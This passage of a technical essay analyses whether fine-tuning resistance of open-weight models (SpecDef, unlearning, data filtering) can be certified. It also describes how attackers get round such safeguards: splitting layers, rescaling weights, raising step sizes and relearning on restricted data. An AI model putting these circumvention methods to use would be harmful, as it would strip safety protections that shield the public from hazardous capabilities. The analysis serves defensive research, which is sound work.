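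A certificate that uses only the divergence and λ has a much lower limit. It must also hold for the best joint predictor $h^*$, whose error on R is at most λ, so the certificate must be zero if the attacker would accept that error. Adding the released model's errors on A and R rules out $h^*$, but the certificate must still hold for every network with those two errors, including any that are easy to repair.

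The feature versions of the theory do somewhat better, because they depend on the features the released network computes. But attention rescaling doesn't change those features, so it doesn't change the feature divergence $d_\varphi$, the joint error $\lambda_\varphi$ or the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of non-transferable learning either. All three would have been identical for the BERT model that recovered in 280 updates and the one that recovered in 25.

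The rescaling that Dinh and colleagues describe instead multiplies hidden features by a constant. If the last layer can have weights of any size, it can absorb the constant, so $d_\varphi$ and $\lambda_\varphi$ still do not change, but MMD with a fixed kernel does. Suppose the features of A all lie at one point and those of R at another, one unit away. With the kernel $e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}$, the MMD is $2 - 2e^{-1} = 1.26$. Multiplying the features by 3 raises it to almost 2, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 0.02, although the outputs are the same in all three cases.

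The ceiling therefore doesn't apply to a fixed-kernel MMD under this rescaling, but MMD is still no better as a certificate. Tripling the features triples the last layer's gradients, and each gradient descent step on that layer then moves the outputs nine times as far. As long as training stays stable, the release with the higher MMD recovers faster under a last-layer attack. A developer can remove MMD's dependence on feature scale by setting the kernel's width in proportion to the typical distance between features, but the ceiling then applies again.

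### Measurements that depend on the weights

A developer could instead measure something that rescaling changes, such as the curvature of the loss. Rosati and colleagues use this effect of rescaling as a defence in their paper on convergence rates. Their method, SpecDef, greatly increases the largest factors by which a few weight matrices stretch their inputs (their top singular values), and adds layers that cancel the effect on the outputs. The loss then curves so sharply that ordinary training steps overshoot, while steps small enough to be stable make almost no progress.

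On an unlearned Llama model, a strong version of SpecDef made training diverge within about ten updates at all five learning rates tested, and general ability barely changed. SpecDef also has a proof that it slows standard optimizers, assuming the attacker trains the weights as released. The reparameterization ceiling doesn't contradict the proof, because of this assumption and because equivalent models can have different curvature.

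The same paper proves that a better-informed attacker can undo the defence. By splitting each affected layer into $k$ layers, the attacker can reduce the largest singular value from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$. Replacing one layer with four reduces a value of 10,000 to 10. The model grows in proportion to $k$, but the developer has to raise $M$ exponentially in $k$ to offset the split. If attackers can change the parameterization, a certificate of slow recovery must hold for the fastest-recovering version they can reach, not just the version the developer measured.

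Some attacks don't depend on the parameterization. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, point out that training paths differ between parameterizations only because ordinary gradient descent measures distance in whatever coordinates it is given. If the measure of distance changes along with the coordinates, the paths match, at least in the limit of very small steps. Their analysis covers changes between coordinate systems and leaves symmetries within a single system, such as attention rescaling, to later work. The ceiling would equal the actual hitting time for an attack that treated all equivalent models alike, but a developer would still need to prove that this time is long.

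### When every equivalent model is slow

Rosati and colleagues present their result as a limit on certificates based on information alone. Filtering or unlearning can still slow an attack, and a bound below the ceiling can be useful if the ceiling is high.

Unrelated facts provide an example. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions whose answers are random, independent of each other and independent of the released weights. An attacker who trains on four new questions per update has seen $4t$ of them after $t$ updates. The model can do no better than 25% on the rest, so its expected accuracy is at most

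$$\frac{4t + 0.25\,(1000 - 4t)}{1000}.$$

Reaching 60% takes at least 117 updates, and no rescaling can change that. The absence of information does give a certificate here, because the attacker's data has to supply each answer. The guarantee is small, since 117 updates take very little compute and larger batches would reduce the number. It also fails when general knowledge or shortcuts in the test help the model answer, as they do on WMDP-Bio.

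For more realistic tasks, Rosati and colleagues prove a bound in the opposite direction, showing that recovery takes at most a certain number of updates if the gradient stays large enough relative to the remaining loss throughout training. This bound can show that a release is easy to repair. To show that a release is hard to repair, a developer would have to bound the total progress any allowed attack can make from start to finish, which requires assumptions about the attacker as well as measurements of the model.

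No one has yet proved such a bound, so the evidence on filtering comes from attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), considers filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open weights, because undoing it often takes much more fine-tuning than undoing later interventions. But the institute's own experiments show that filtering can still be undone with little fine-tuning. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering selectively reduced performance on viral proteins, and recovery cost more for larger models. Fine-tuning the largest model on the removed virus families restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing.

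*DETER* (2026) tries to improve on filtering by alternating ordinary pretraining with steps that suppress the restricted subject. It too measures resistance by fine-tuning the finished model on that subject.

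## What assumptions about the attacker would give a guarantee?

A guarantee can be proved if there is a limit on how much an attacker can change the model. The simplest certificates assume a limit on how many answers an attack changes, or on how much each training step can lower the loss. A provider that runs the fine-tuning on its own computers can enforce such limits, but anyone who downloads the weights can ignore them.

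In their paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues call a certificate *attack-relative* if it covers one fully specified attack and *robust* if it covers every attack in a larger family. The certificates below are easy to prove because they cover narrow families of attacks.

### Limiting how many answers change

Let $h$ be the released model and $h'$ the model after an attack. As with a teacher and its student, the two disagree on any input that only $h'$ gets right, so

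$$\varepsilon_R(h') \geq \varepsilon_R(h) - \varepsilon_R(h, h').$$

If the released model gets 90% of R wrong and the attack changes at most 20% of its answers on R, the attacked model still gets at least 70% wrong. The inequality holds for every attack, but it helps only if the developer has some reason to expect the attack to change few answers. An attack that gives the restricted digit reader the ordinary network's accuracy has to change at least 85% of its answers on MNIST.

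A limit on training can support a guarantee. Suppose the attacker trains only the last layer, by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss with step size $\eta$, and no feature vector is longer than $B$. Each step moves the weights for any one label by at most $\eta B$. That changes the label's score on any input by at most $\eta B^2$, and the gap between two labels' scores by at most $2\eta B^2$. With $B = 10$ and $\eta = 0.001$, a gap can close by at most 0.2 per step.

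Non-transferable learning can make a wrong label score far above the right one, because its objective keeps rewarding errors until the right label's probability is around $10^{-22}$. At that probability, the gap between the two scores is about 50, and closing it takes at least 250 steps. If the gap is at least 50 on 85% of R, the error on R stays at 85% or more for the first 249 steps, whatever data the attacker trains on.

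This certificate is valid, but an attacker can easily evade it. Raising the step size to 0.1 cuts the minimum from 250 steps to 3. Dividing the last layer's weights by 100 keeps every top answer but shrinks the gap to 0.5, which also cuts the minimum to 3 steps at the original step size. Replacing the last layer removes the gap, and retraining the earlier layers changes the features that the proof holds fixed.

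### Limiting how fast the loss can fall

A second certificate covers training of all the weights. Suppose the attacker uses gradient descent with step size $\eta$, and the gradient of the loss is never longer than $G$. Each step moves the weights a distance of at most $\eta G$. The loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance, so one step lowers it by at most $\eta G^2$. The number of steps is therefore at least

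$$\frac{\text{starting loss} - \text{goal}}{\eta G^2}.$$

A ten-class model that gives every label the same probability has a loss of 2.3. If the attacker wants a loss of 0.5 and $G$ is 10, recovery takes at least $1.8 / (0.001 \times 100) = 18$ steps at $\eta = 0.001$. At $\eta = 0.00001$, it takes at least 1,800 steps. The model and data are the same in both cases, and only the attacker's step size differs.

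The developer also has to justify $G$. The bound must hold everywhere the attack might take the weights, so measuring the gradient at release is not enough. In the two-weight model described earlier, the gradient is zero when both weights are zero, but a small change to the weights lets training start.

Clipping can limit the size of each step by shortening any gradient longer than a chosen length. *Gradient Immunity* uses it in its own training on safe data, with a maximum length of 1 and a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-5}$. Plain gradient descent with those settings would move the weights by at most $4 \times 10^{-5}$ per step. If the unclipped gradient's length never exceeded 10, lowering the loss by 1.8 would take at least 4,500 steps.

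The guarantee also depends on the optimizer. AdamW moves each weight by up to roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is, so clipping does little to limit the movement. With eight billion weights and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the model can move a total distance of about 0.9 per step. With $G = 10$, the loss could in principle fall by 9 in a single step, so the certificate shrinks to one step. Real attacks take more steps, but we can't prove that with this argument.

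A certificate on loss also doesn't directly limit error. A ten-class model can have a loss of 1.3 and make no mistakes if it always gives the right label a probability of 0.27 and every other label less. Developers who care about error need the first kind of certificate, or a goal strict enough that no accurate model could miss it.

### Making large steps unstable

If the guarantee depends on small steps, a developer might try to release a model that cannot be trained with large ones. Rosati and colleagues call this approach convergence-rate control and use it in SpecDef, the defence described in the previous section. For the loss $\frac{1}{2}L\theta^2$, where $L$ is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta L$, so the magnitude of $\theta$ grows without limit if $\eta$ is above $2/L$. Raising the curvature from 10 to 10,000 therefore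 lowers this threshold from 0.2 to 0.0002.

Their main theorem connects a network's curvature to its weights. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its largest singular value is the loss's greatest curvature. Suppose one block of the Hessian is a product $ABC$, where $B$ is a weight matrix and $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the other layers. Then

$$\text{greatest curvature} \geq q\, s_A\, s_C\, \sigma_1(B).$$

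$\sigma_1(B)$ is the largest singular value of $B$, and $s_A$ and $s_C$ are singular values of $A$ and $C$. The factor $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the direction that $B$ stretches most aligns with the relevant directions of $A$ and $C$.

Suppose the factors other than $\sigma_1(B)$ multiply to 0.02. Raising $\sigma_1(B)$ to 10,000 then makes the curvature at least 200, and raising it to a billion increases that minimum to 20 million. If $q$ is zero, the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the curvature. SpecDef therefore multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of several layers, which improves the chance that at least one of them lines up. The calculation took under 15 seconds for ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

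The multiplier has to be very large. On harmful requests at the lowest learning rate, an unmodified Llama model took 293 steps to pass 60% harmful answers. With a multiplier of 1,000, the three runs stopped after an average of 33 steps, when 67% of answers were harmful, although at least one run had damaged the model's general language ability. The defence had mostly sped up the attack, which Rosati and colleagues explain by noting that larger gradients make adaptive optimizers faster as long as training stays stable. With a multiplier of a million, every run diverged within about ten steps, and about 4% of answers or fewer were harmful.

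SpecDef also worked on an image generator that had already unlearned nudity. After fine-tuning, the unprotected model produced nudity in an average of 119 of 205 test images. A model protected by an earlier defence called IMMA did so in 62, and the SpecDef model did so in none.

However, SpecDef prevents fine-tuning on every kind of data. A user who wants to adapt the model to a harmless task faces the same instability as an attacker, so the method is not specific to R.

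### What an informed attacker pays

As the previous section described, an attacker who knows about the defence can undo it by splitting each affected layer into several. Rosati and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with one altered layer. Adding one layer was enough to overcome a multiplier of $10^5$, two overcame $10^6$, and three overcame $10^9$. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions then passed 60% within 30 to 130 steps, compared with 80 steps for the unaltered model.

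Altering every layer increases the computation the attack requires. For a small model that originally had 360 million parameters, the attacker had to make the released version about 4 times larger to undo a multiplier of $10^5$, 6 times larger for $10^6$ and 10 times larger for $10^7$. The time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which would deter few attackers. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might merge the added layers back into the originals.

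Another of their theorems suggests that more sophisticated versions would do no better. If the inputs are bounded and the activation functions don't amplify them, the only way to raise curvature without limit while preserving the outputs is to change the weight matrices, where the splitting attack applies. They conclude that controlling convergence rates cannot secure open weights against capable attackers, though it may prevent users from removing safeguards by accident. The theorem doesn't rule out slow recovery for other reasons, such as a shortage of data about facts the model never learned.

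### Steps that suffice and steps that are necessary

Rosati and colleagues describe SpecDef as provably slowing standard optimizers. They do prove that it raises the curvature, but their formulas for the number of steps don't set a minimum. For an accelerated form of gradient descent on a convex loss with curvature at most $L$, starting at distance $d$ from the best weights, the paper gives

$$k \geq \sqrt{\frac{2Ld^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

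as the number of steps to get within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss. The appendix calls this a lower bound, but the proof shows that this many steps are always *enough*. The same is true of its formula for ordinary gradient descent on losses that need not be convex, $k \geq L^2d^2/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the target length of the gradient. A larger $L$ weakens the promise of fast training, which is different from proving that training will be slow.

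The loss $\frac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$, whose greatest curvature is 100, shows the difference. The attacker wants to reduce the loss from 50 to 0.5 with a step size of 0.01.

| Starting point | Starting loss | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$, $b = 0$ | 50 | 1 |
| $a = 0$, $b = 10$ | 50 | 230 |

For the first starting point, the accelerated formula gives 19 steps, but one is enough. High curvature slows recovery only if the attacker has to move in a direction where the loss is much flatter. Optimization theory has true lower bounds that grow with $L$, but they apply to the hardest loss in a class, which may not be the one the attacker faces.

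A minimum for a particular loss needs an assumption about the flat direction. Suppose the loss is quadratic, with curvature $L$ in its steepest direction and $\mu$ in a direction the attacker must travel. A constant step size below $2/L$ shrinks the remaining distance in the flat direction by a factor of no less than $1 - 2\mu/L$ per step. Reducing that distance tenfold therefore takes at least

$$\frac{\ln 10}{-\ln(1 - 2\mu/L)}$$

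steps. With $\mu = 1$, this comes to 114 steps when $L$ is 100 and about 11,500 when $L$ is 10,000.

Here higher curvature does guarantee slower recovery, provided that $\mu$ stays the same. SpecDef's theorem does not show that it does, and multiplying singular values could steepen the direction the attacker needs along with the others. This may partly explain why moderate multipliers made some attacks faster.

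### Other analyses with conditions attached

Several other papers analyse recovery under stated assumptions, and their conclusions also fall short of a minimum number of steps.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure resistance by adding up a model's excess loss over the whole course of relearning. A model that stays bad for longer scores higher. They assume a convex loss and gradient descent whose step size is one divided by the greatest curvature. The delay then lies between zero and

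$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\left(\text{starting loss} - \text{lowest loss}\right),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the greatest and smallest curvatures. Their unlearning method tries to make this upper limit large. Both starting points in the table above have the same upper limit, $100 \times 50 = 5{,}000$, but their delays are 50 and about 2,500. A developer who raises the limit has only made a long delay possible.

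Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look at the directions in which unlearning changes a model's features. They found that most of the change follows the few directions in which features vary most, and that relearning often reverses over 90% of it. They treat training as approximately linear and assume that the attacker's data vary mainly in the same directions. The share of the change in direction $k$ that relearning undoes after $T$ steps is then about

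$$1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2 T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the features in that direction and $c$ is a constant. If $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for a major direction and 0.001 for a minor one, 50 steps undo 99% of the first change and 5% of the second. The minor change also reaches 99% after 5,000 steps. They argue separately that conflicting gradients would prevent this in practice.

Their method confines unlearning to the minor directions. They tested it by retraining Llama models on 80% of the forgotten cybersecurity questions and measuring accuracy on the rest. Adding the method to RMU reduced accuracy after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. It helped more with CIR, which removes the major directions from the gradients, and an unlearning method called MLP Breaking, reducing accuracy from 37.2% to 31.6%. The formula is an approximation that depends on the attacker's data and optimizer,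 and in a linear analysis, $c$ grows in proportion to the learning rate.

When a defence simulates an attack during training, the real attack may be longer than the simulated one. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026) simulates a single harmful step of fixed length and favours weights from which that step makes little progress, but this doesn't limit the progress an attacker can make over the next hundred steps.

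*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) analyses this mismatch. The defender wants to adjust the weights so that the model stays safe after $n$ steps of attack, but simulates only $m$ of them. For small steps and a smooth loss, the relative error in the defender's gradient is at most about

$$\eta\, n L_h + \eta\,(n - m)\, r L_s.$$

$L_h$ and $L_s$ are the maximum curvatures of the harmful and safe losses, and $r$ is the maximum ratio of the harmful gradient's length to the safe gradient's. With $\eta = 0.0001$, both curvatures at 10, $r = 1$ and a real attack of 100 steps, simulating 10 steps gives a limit of 0.19, and simulating all 100 gives 0.10. Longer simulations therefore let the defender train more accurately, but the result doesn't establish how safe the trained model will be.

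The proof also assumes that the defender simulates the attack with the attacker's own data and learning rate. The paper's experiments suggest that the attacker's data affect how well the defense works. After fine-tuning on unsafe examples from the BeaverTails dataset, the defended model complied with 18% of the requests in one test, compared with 56% for a model that had only ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on the Toxic-DPO dataset, the rates were 71% and 76%.

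*Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*, a July 2026 paper by Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, addresses SpecDef's lack of a specific target. In their later paper, Rosati and colleagues say this line of work provides convergence guarantees under specified attack assumptions. If a developer estimates a guarantee from a sample of R, it can cover only attackers whose data resemble that sample. The guarantee would also need some protection against reparameterization, since the splitting attack works on the weights and doesn't depend on the data.

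### Who controls each assumption

These guarantees depend on the attack's step size, optimizer, data, parameterization and compute. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an interface without giving them the weights, so the company controls most of these choices.

| Assumption | Fine-tuning through a provider's interface | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | The provider sets or caps it | The attacker chooses it |
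| Optimizer | The provider chooses it | The attacker chooses it |
| Data | The provider can screen and reweight it, but will miss some harmful examples | The attacker can use anything they can obtain |
| Parameterization | The customer cannot change it | The attacker can rescale, split or merge layers |
| Compute | The provider can cap the number of steps | Only the attacker's budget limits it |

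If a provider uses plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.00001, can justify $G = 10$, and allows 1,000 steps, the loss on R can fall by at most 1.0, from 2.3 to 1.3. The step limit has to cover all training since the original release, because otherwise a customer could resume training in a new job.

The same limit also applies to legitimate customers. If gradient norms on their tasks are also at most 10, their loss can't fall by more than 1.0. A cap strict enough to protect R may therefore leave the service of little use, unless the model's starting loss is much closer to the target on permitted tasks than on R.

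Controlling the data could help separate the two. *Antibody* (2026) weights training examples so that the model learns less from harmful ones. If harmful examples supply only 1% of each update and the rest do nothing to lower the loss on R, the 18-step minimum becomes about 1,800. The second condition is harder to justify. *Antibody* argues that an update on a harmless example barely affects dissimilar harmful ones, but TransNTL restored accuracy on R using only distorted images from A, and training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking. Screening can also let some harmful examples through, and *Gradient Immunity* acknowledges that its protection breaks down when this happens.

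A provider can also run the fine-tuned model on R before making it available, count how many answers have changed, and refuse to serve it if too many have. With 1,000 random R inputs, a measured change of 20% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. This check needs no theory about training, but it doesn't cover customers who disguise their inputs, relabel the answers or use them to train another model.

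Once the weights are public, the provider no longer controls the step size, optimizer or parameterization. Proofs that rely on them may still apply to accidental damage by ordinary users, who have no reason to defeat the safeguards. The assumptions most likely to hold against a determined attacker are about scarce resources, such as labelled R data that few people can obtain or a budget too small for pretraining. Rosati and colleagues suggest that hardware attestation or functional encryption might eventually offer security guarantees. These would restrict how people can run or modify the weights, so the weights would no longer be open in the usual sense.

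### Carrying the guarantee to nearby domains

Domain adaptation theory becomes useful again after something else has limited the attack. Suppose a certificate shows that error on R is at least $e$ after every attack in the class $K$, and that all the resulting models belong to $H$. The reversed inequality then applies to each of them:

$$\varepsilon_N(h') \geq e - \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_R, D_N) - \lambda_{RN}.$$

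If $e$ is 0.70, half the divergence is 0.10, and the joint error is 0.05, then the error on N is at least 0.55 after any permitted attack. This inequality failed earlier because fine-tuning could bring the error on R close to zero, which the certificate now rules out.

For deep networks, the divergence will usually be too large for this to work. A provider that allows training only of the last layer can use a smaller class. Since the features stay fixed, the divergence $d_\varphi$ between the features of R and N, measured at release, remains valid after the attack. The released and attacked models are both last layers on those features, so the share of answers that changes on N exceeds the share on R by at most half of $d_\varphi$. Hence

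$$\varepsilon_N(h') \geq \varepsilon_N(h) - \varepsilon_R(h, h') - \tfrac{1}{2}d_\varphi.$$

Suppose the provider has used its unrestricted model to show that the released model gets at least 80% of N wrong. If training changes at most 5% of answers on R and half of $d_\varphi$ is 0.10, the error on N stays at 65% or more. This bound doesn't include the joint error $\lambda_\varphi$, which matters because a restriction that scrambles the features would make $\lambda_\varphi$ large. The divergence may also be fairly small in practice, since restricted networks tend to process inputs that resemble R the same way they process R.

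A customer might train on N instead of R, so the limit on changed answers has to hold for any training data. A certificate that assumes the attacker trains on a particular sample of R doesn't meet this requirement. The bound on the last layer's scores does, because it depends only on the step size, the number of steps and the length of the features.
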